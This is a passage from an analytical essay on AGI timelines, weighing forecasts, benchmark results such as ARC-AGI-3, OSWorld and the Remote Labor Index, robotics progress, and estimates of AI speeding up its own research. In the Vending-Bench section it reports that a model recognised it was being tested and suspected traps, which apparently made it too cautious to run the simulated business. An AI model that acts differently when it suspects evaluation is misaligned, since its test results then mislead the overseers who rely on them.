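| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the present speedup, *U* the speedup at which the milestone arrives, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

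*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. His November 2027 date comes from a fuller model that also accounts for AI speeding up the research.

The date depends heavily on *u*, which nobody has measured well. Employees at Anthropic put their own speedup at about 4 on average, which would bring the milestone forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With *u* = 1.2, the date would be spring 2029.

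Lifland set his forecast later than the model's because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same adjustment to an earlier model's forecast and thinks he was right to, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Halstead likewise lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

These dates lasted less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to a post of his quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

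Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November. Such a bad failure gave them good reason to change their forecasts, but also less reason to trust the model's new output. They checked that output against several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use the same METR estimate or figures from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

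The AI Futures group's definition doesn't explain why the group's dates are so much earlier than the panel's. An AI that can automate all white-collar work would meet most of the panel's standard, apart from cost and public release. The AI Futures group gives such an AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered six months before the METR estimate, but the group's dates were already much earlier than the panel's then. One difference in what they are forecasting is that the AI Futures dates assume nobody deliberately slows development, whereas the panel had to allow for that possibility.

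### Which way the dates are moving

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both of the panel's surveys also came to expect a larger impact from AI by 2040. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating on a ten-point scale rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Because these are the same people, a change in who answered can't explain the rise.

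Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, looks like an exception. It has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system that can pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), a test of common sense and a school maths exam, and can play an old video game. The harder one requires, among other things, a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose the machine, according to the copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also includes a robotics task, so its date isn't directly comparable with forecasts for office work.

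| Forecast | Earlier date | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2032 (February 2025) | October 2032 (July 2026) |

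Kokotajlo's earlier date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Metaculus date for weakly general AI slipped by 16 months in under a year, but part of that slip is noise rather than lost confidence among forecasters. The date was already October 2027 in February 2025 and had returned to October 2027 by the end of October 2025 (Anthony, 2020), so April was a low point.

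The rest is mostly the effect of time passing, as with Legg's old curve. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If the chance of arrival stays steady between those dates, the forecast implied about a 37% chance by late July 2026, when the system had still not arrived. Half of the remaining 63% falls before May 2029, so forecasters who had learned nothing else in those eleven months should have moved their median to about then. They moved it only to August 2028, which means they had become more optimistic about the pace of AI.

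This calculation doesn't make the date itself reliable. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* can resolve through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers, but companies have little reason to enter their best model in a Turing test or teach it a video game from the 1980s. Some of the probability after 2028 may therefore reflect delays in testing a system that could already pass.

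## Whether language models are on a path to general ability

Even if a language model alone never matches people across the full range of cognitive work, AGI may not be far away. Companies now add reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools such as search engines to text prediction, so LeCun could be right about pure language models and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

Something like this has already happened on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without extra reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, after years of growth in size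 and data. Models that reason before they answer began to succeed in late 2024, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. LeCun was right about plain text prediction on these puzzles, but developers closed most of the remaining gap in under two years by adding reasoning.

LeCun's long timeline therefore depends on a stronger claim, that no system built around a language model will reach AGI, whatever developers add. Legg thinks additions will be enough. Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs could count as additions or as a new foundation, depending on what they are. If a company reached AGI by attaching a JEPA-style predictor to a language model, LeCun and Legg could both say they had been right.

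### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in each puzzle or uses symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about five minutes on average. Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

That score may overstate how well the model copes with new problems. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of this type, solve them, check the answers by program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both early versions of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colour code the puzzles use.

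ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but gets no rules or stated goal. The player has to try the controls, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation made the private ones harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games would help less.

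The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1, and nothing if it doesn't finish. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

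| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The March score is close to zero. A model would get 0.5% by finishing only the first level of every game, using nearly four times as many actions as a human. Six months later, the top score on an equally sparse setup was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

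The foundation says that people can solve all of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and considered a game only if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level also comes from the people who finished it. An ordinary person would probably fail some of these games, so a model that matches the baseline has done better than the typical person in Legg's definition of minimal AGI.

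Astra's method challenges LeCun's claim that agents built on language models can't predict what their actions will do. As it played, Astra wrote itself notes in a kind of algebra that recorded where each object was, how the objects affected one another and which moves should come next. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, these included a model of how the patrols move and a script that checked the model's predictions against what happened. This closely resembles the planning method LeCun proposes, except that Astra wrote its predictor in code and symbols during the game.

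LeCun would probably reply that a small grid, unlike a kitchen, is easy to write down in symbols. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing in them resembles the carpet that comes into view unpredictably. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own test, and for that reason doesn't call Astra AGI. Developers may also have trained their models on imitations of the games, as they probably did with the earlier puzzles. The private games were meant to make such training less useful, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much it helped.

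Even so, the result favours Legg's side of the argument. In April the foundation cited reasoning models' limited ability to cover new domains as a key reason they fell short of AGI, and by September it was calling Astra a step change. Sceptics can still argue that the games are too simple, but they can no longer claim that language models with additions cannot learn them.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

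A harness is the software around a model that shows it each new situation, controls what it remembers and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model keep only the notes it writes for itself between turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (called compaction), so that the model can build on earlier work.

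Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The technology site TNW also published the comparison, then explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures came from different harnesses. It added that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off. That is 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum effort.

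TNW is right that the comparison was unfair, but its headline exaggerates. Some harnesses do supply the intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, because they had written in strategies that suited only some games. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, and Astra did well with it on nearly every private game.

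OpenAI had argued in July that the standard setup was the problem. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Under the standard harness, Astra kept only what it chose to write down, a limit that would also hamper a person, and its score was more than a third lower.

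### Office work and freelance projects

Wordless games test learning, but OSWorld 2.0 is closer to paid work. It contains 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Yuan and colleagues' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contrasts them with the short, narrow tasks of earlier tests. An agent has to move between several applications, use specialised software and realistic files, and leave the computer in the right final state.

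Scores on this test come in two forms, and they can give very different impressions. Each job gets a mark *s* between 0 and 1 for how much of the final result is right. As *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them, for *N* jobs:

- partial score = 100 × (sum of all the marks)/*N*
- binary score = 100 × (number of jobs with *s* = 1)/*N*

An agent that prepares ten invoices and gets one wrong might score 90% with partial credit, but it scores zero under all-or-nothing grading.

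On the later version 2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has a partial score of 89 and a strict (binary) score of 55, up from 87 and 53 for the best earlier Claude model, according to Mowshowitz. The jobs it failed account for the other 34 points of partial credit, so its average mark on those was 34/45, or about 76%. It rarely gets a job completely wrong. The scores are about what we would expect if every job had five independent parts and the agent got each part right 89% of the time, because 0.89⁵ is about 56%.

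People who expect AGI soon can point out that an AI now does most of a 90-minute job correctly, and that further training tends to remove small slips. A sceptic would say that 45 jobs in 100 contain a mistake that someone has to find. Checking can take nearly as long as doing the work. The binary score is the better guide for a business deciding whether to replace an employee, while the partial score is better for judging how much improvement is still needed.

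Results from different research groups are also hard to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets the agent type commands as well as click on the screen, while most of the official baselines can only click and type as a person would. *RSIAgent*, which studies an agent that explores new software to get better at using it, reports results only for the 82 jobs that run offline.

The Remote Labor Index is much harder. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered from 358 freelancers. The projects include architecture, 3D models, video, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, with no partial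 credit for nearly finished projects.

| Agent or model | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

When the index came out, its 97% failure rate made it popular with sceptics, and United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented it as a reality check for the industry. Since then, the number of projects the best agent finishes has risen from about six to 39. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* acknowledges that part of the improvement comes from better software around the models. The July figure is already out of date, since Mowshowitz singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the index as large and important.

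The success rate can't keep multiplying by six because it can't exceed 100%, but the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) can keep growing. They rose about 7.5-fold between October 2025 and July 2026. If they did so again every nine months, the success rate would reach about 59% in April 2027 and 92% in January 2028. This projection is weak because it rests on only two scores, and the surrounding software changed between them. But it shows why a score of 16% reassures some people and alarms others.

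In *Import AI 464* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees the rise as a reason to ask whether AI's abilities will expand faster than the work in which people keep an advantage. Brand and Burnham are more cautious in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they actually want and adapt when they change their minds.

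Progress is uneven even among computer tasks. LeCun has named law as a strength of language models, but GPT-6 Astra scores 8.6% and Fable 5.2 scores 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Legg's test for minimal AGI would rule out a jagged system.

### Robots, cars and housework

LeCun's favourite examples are physical tasks, and developers have recently made progress on such tasks with descendants of language models called vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Google DeepMind released its newest one in November 2026, as Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 used it to take loose metal brackets from bins at two Mercedes-Benz factories and put them in trays in the order that each car needed. The company reports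 a success rate of 96%, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

It's hard to know how good that is. DeepMind calls the work a pilot and has not published the number of trials, their length or the speed of the production line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The company also hasn't made clear what counts as one success. If a success is one bracket placed correctly, all ten brackets in a tray would be right only 66% of the time. In the laboratory, the model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow and moving liquid with a pipette. Those are relative gains, so if the predecessor succeeded at a task 40% of the time, the new model would succeed between 52% and 80% of the time.

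The factory pilot supports the view that language models can serve as the basis for physical skill, but it is weak evidence that text alone is enough. The training for Gemini Robotics 2.5 included human demonstrations, simulated trials and 5,000 hours of touch data from robots handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). LeCun has consistently said that AI needs more than text, and the robots' developers evidently agree.

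Fable 5.2 is a harder case for him because it is a general model that Anthropic sells mainly for coding, finance and science. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress in robotics, including on tasks for which the company never explicitly trained the model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which the AI uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, which is two months older, scored 27.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Most systems built specifically to control robots also did worse than Fable 5.2.

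If independent testers confirm this, general training is carrying over to physical control, which should hardly happen if LeCun's argument is right. For now the main evidence is a simulation and a company video in which robots solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. Simulations leave out real-world complications such as a greasy cup handle. The score also leaves plenty of room for failure, and a robot that drops one plate in three would be of little use in a home.

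Robots are still weak at housework. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators wearing headsets take control remotely for chores the robot couldn't do. Such a robot's ability to load a dishwasher therefore depends partly on a person.

Driverless taxis give both sides some evidence. Waymo, the largest American operator, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week by the end of 2025, so machines can now drive. But its cars work only in areas the company has prepared for, and they have needed vastly more practice than LeCun's 17-year-old. That supports LeCun's point about how slowly machines learn. The point matters much less for what they will be able to do, because a company can copy one trained system into every car it owns. The taxis are also weak evidence that language models will become generally capable, because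 developers train driving systems mainly on driving data.

### What LeCun's own approach has produced

LeCun's alternative has to meet the same standard. Meta published V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while he was still its chief AI scientist. The researchers first used the JEPA method to train the model on more than a million hours of video, then added 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that it could learn what each movement does. Given a picture of the goal, the model searched for the movements whose predicted result came closest to that picture. In laboratories that were not in its training data, robot arms under its control picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time.

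This is good evidence that such a model can plan, and 62 hours is very little robot data. The million hours of video fit less well with LeCun's argument about children. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as much visual input as a four-year-old has had and could do far less, so it still lacks whatever lets a child learn so quickly.

LeCun has since worked with Lucas Maes and others on LeWorldModel, a much smaller system with about 15 million parameters. It learns directly from pixels and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models, according to French Tech Journal. Its training objective has only two terms, one that rewards accurate prediction and one that prevents collapse. This simplicity would make the method cheaper and easier to train if it holds up on larger problems. Its demonstrations so far involve fairly simple control tasks, so the result provides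 little evidence about whether the approach can lead to general ability.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, plans to use its world models in machines such as drones and robotaxis, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* reports that AMI had no product in use in March 2026, while rivals such as Skild were already selling software for working robots. AMI had launched only that January, so the lack of a product doesn't show that it has failed. LeCun's timeline doesn't depend on AMI's success, since world models and language models could both fall short.

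Language-model companies have also taken up world models, which weakens LeCun's case. Google uses Gemini 4 Argon, one of its language models, to turn a filmed scene into a detailed simulation, and then trains robots on thousands of simulated attempts. LeCun would object that a simulator used in training isn't the same as a model that the robot uses before it acts, but the distinction may not matter to a company that only wants the robot to work.

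### Learning on the job

Legg and Hassabis both identify continual learning as a gap, since developers normally fix a model's parameters before release. A model can still use the information in its context. Astra, for example, can work out an unfamiliar game from scratch and then play it more efficiently than most people. But it starts the next game with the same parameters, and any lasting improvement depends on what the software around it has saved.

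Saved notes work less well over long periods. In Vending-Bench, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Mowshowitz relays a report from Andon Labs, the company behind the test, that Fable 5.2 did poorly, paying 40% more for its stock and struggling with memory. The model had also recognised the test and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. This may have made it too cautious to run the business properly, so the result isn't clean evidence about memory.

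The alternative is to let the model's parameters change. Test-time training does this on a small scale by adjusting a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers. The method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in the foundation's 2024 contest. The 2020 winner, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored about 20%. But each adjustment is made for a single puzzle, so the model doesn't build up knowledge over time.

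SEAL, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2025, goes further by having the model write its own study material about a passage and train on it. The model's share of correct answers about passages it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it absorbed more passages, it gradually got worse on the earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A model that forgets old information whenever it learns something new would not be an improvement on one that can reliably look up stored notes.

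Supporters of short timelines reply that models don't have to learn on their own because developers can retrain them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, the maker of the Apollo robot, says the robot's models improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training before they went to the Mercedes factories. Retraining every two months may be enough for skills that thousands of customers share, but it's much less useful for the habits of one office, which the developer never sees and may have no right to train on.

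This disagreement would be fairly easy to test. A company could give an AI system the same job for six months, with no retraining by its developer, and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first. The company would also have to check that the system still does well on the tasks it learned early on. Legg expects systems much like today's to pass such a test once they have a better memory. If they were still failing at the end of 2028, despite years of effort and near-maximum scores on every other test, LeCun's view that the foundation is wrong would look much stronger.

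## Whether AI can speed up its own development enough

Even if researchers know what today's models lack, they may need many years to supply it. Karpathy, for example, expected this to take about a decade. The shortest AGI forecasts depend on AI doing much of this research, so that ten years of work is done in one or two.

### How the loop works

In outline, the process is simple:

1. A company uses its best model in its own research, to write code, run experiments and analyse the results.
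2. Its researchers find improvements sooner, such as a training method that needs half the computing power for the same performance.
3. The company uses these improvements to train a better model.
4. The better model speeds up research more than the last one did, and the company starts again at step 1.

Using AI to speed up AI research won't necessarily make progress accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times faster, but each further improvement of the same size takes *d* times as much research as the one before. If staff and computing power stay the same, each improvement takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *s* is larger than *d*.

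With *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.25, a first trip of 12 months is followed by trips of about 10, 8 and 7 months. If we swap the two numbers, the later trips take about 14, 17 and 21 months, so progress slows even though every model is a better research assistant than the last.

A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. The four trips in the faster example take just over three years, which is too long for most of the forecasts. They would take less than two years if *s* were 2.5. Neither number is well known. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes wide disagreement among experts at a July 2025 workshop. Some thought dramatic acceleration was possible, while others saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

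### Why most of the code is not most of the work

Claude writes about 80% of the new code at Anthropic. This sounds as if research there should be several times faster, but writing code is only part of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

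1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67. To double the pace of research, AI has to speed up work that takes more than half of the researchers' time.

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that part is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if that part takes no time |
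|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Anthropic has run into this limit as Claude has produced more code and human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A later Anthropic study found that the company's AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up and supervising AI also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

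People who expect rapid acceleration can also cite the waiting time as support for their view. If an agent works for only a fifth of its session and spends the rest waiting for human attention, one that never had to wait could do five times as much. Removing this current limit on research could therefore bring a very large gain.

Limits on computing power are harder to overcome. A training experiment that takes a week on a thousand chips still takes a week even if AI writes the code in an hour. OpenAI found that its researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its supply of computing power had also grown greatly, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from AI.

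The formula can also underestimate the benefit, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes almost no effort to write, a team can build tools it would not have bothered with before, or test an idea on many small models before committing to a large run. The limit of 1.67 therefore applies only to the old mix of work, and a team that changes its mix may do better.

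### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built its "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), and this would be its main advance over the intern.

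High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents between January and August, although every category of research work grew. Over about six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

The more dramatic numbers in OpenAI's report measure effort. By mid-August, its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Hours an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as hours spent on a good one. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

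Anthropic's index tries to measure how much of the research AI is doing. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work had reached AL5.

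The word "leads" suggests more than the definition requires, since a person still chooses the task and checks the result. Which level counts as automation also matters. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway there if "substantially" means AL4, but far past that point if AL3 is enough.

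Neither share measures the speed of research. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to supervise what it does.

### The estimate of a twofold speedup

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements (Benzinga, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that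 the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

Anthropic's public report made the company seem further from a doubling than its own numbers implied. METR concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

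METR's November 2026 estimate, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward, is the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Zvi reported that Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

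The interval makes the result look more precise than it is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to AGI forecasts, because a company that speeds up partly by catching up with its rivals doesn't advance the whole field by the same amount. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and equal increases on the index, as on METR's time horizon, don't necessarily represent equal gains in capability.

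Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Anthropic has also tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and more researchers should speed up progress with or without AI. METR had staffing data and still credited AI with most of the gain, but readers have to take that judgment largely on trust.

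Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions, saying the details would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research but it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

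Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, their answers had implied about half that multiple.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. When Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their own speedup. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if each technical employee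 could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

Even so, the employees and METR could both be roughly right. If AI makes half of the research process six times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 1.71 times. If AI makes that same half 12 times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.85 times. The doubling in reported productivity would then have raised the pace of research by only 8%, so a steep rise in the survey answers is weak evidence that research itself is speeding up.

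### Choosing what to study

The slow half probably includes deciding which questions to ask and which results to believe. McCandlish reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's interviews suggested that the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting people, although its staff saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more.

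Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, models do much better when someone has already settled the question. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

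Naam argues that AI does far worse on real research tasks than benchmarks imply, mostly using data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail. METR's estimate is for Anthropic, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Both could also be true at one company if its models were improving twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks but much more slowly on messy ones.

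Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. METR's estimate two months later doesn't refute them. Anthropic was already adding staff and computing power before the acceleration, and this growth presumably offset the rising difficulty of further gains. AI's help was in addition to that growth, and without the extra people and chips it might be too small to keep the pace from falling.

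### The reply from those who expect acceleration

Supporters of short timelines answer that a single measurement doesn't show how quickly these numbers are changing. Todd wrote earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal. By November, Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's index that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year.

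A share that starts near zero can grow very fast while AI takes over the easiest tasks, so this extrapolation deserves some suspicion. But recent cautious forecasts have been too low. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not sure of this, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

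Amdahl's law also offers these forecasters some support. In the table above, raising AI's share of the work from 40% to 60% increases the overall speedup from 1.6 to 2.2, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases the speedup from 3.6 to 6.9. The last tasks that AI takes over add far more speed than the first. If companies do get that far, most of the acceleration would come late and quite suddenly, and we would expect modest figures in 2026 along the way. But if the last 20% turns out to be the research judgment that agents lack, progress could never exceed five times the old pace, however good AI became at the rest.

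### How much speed a short forecast needs

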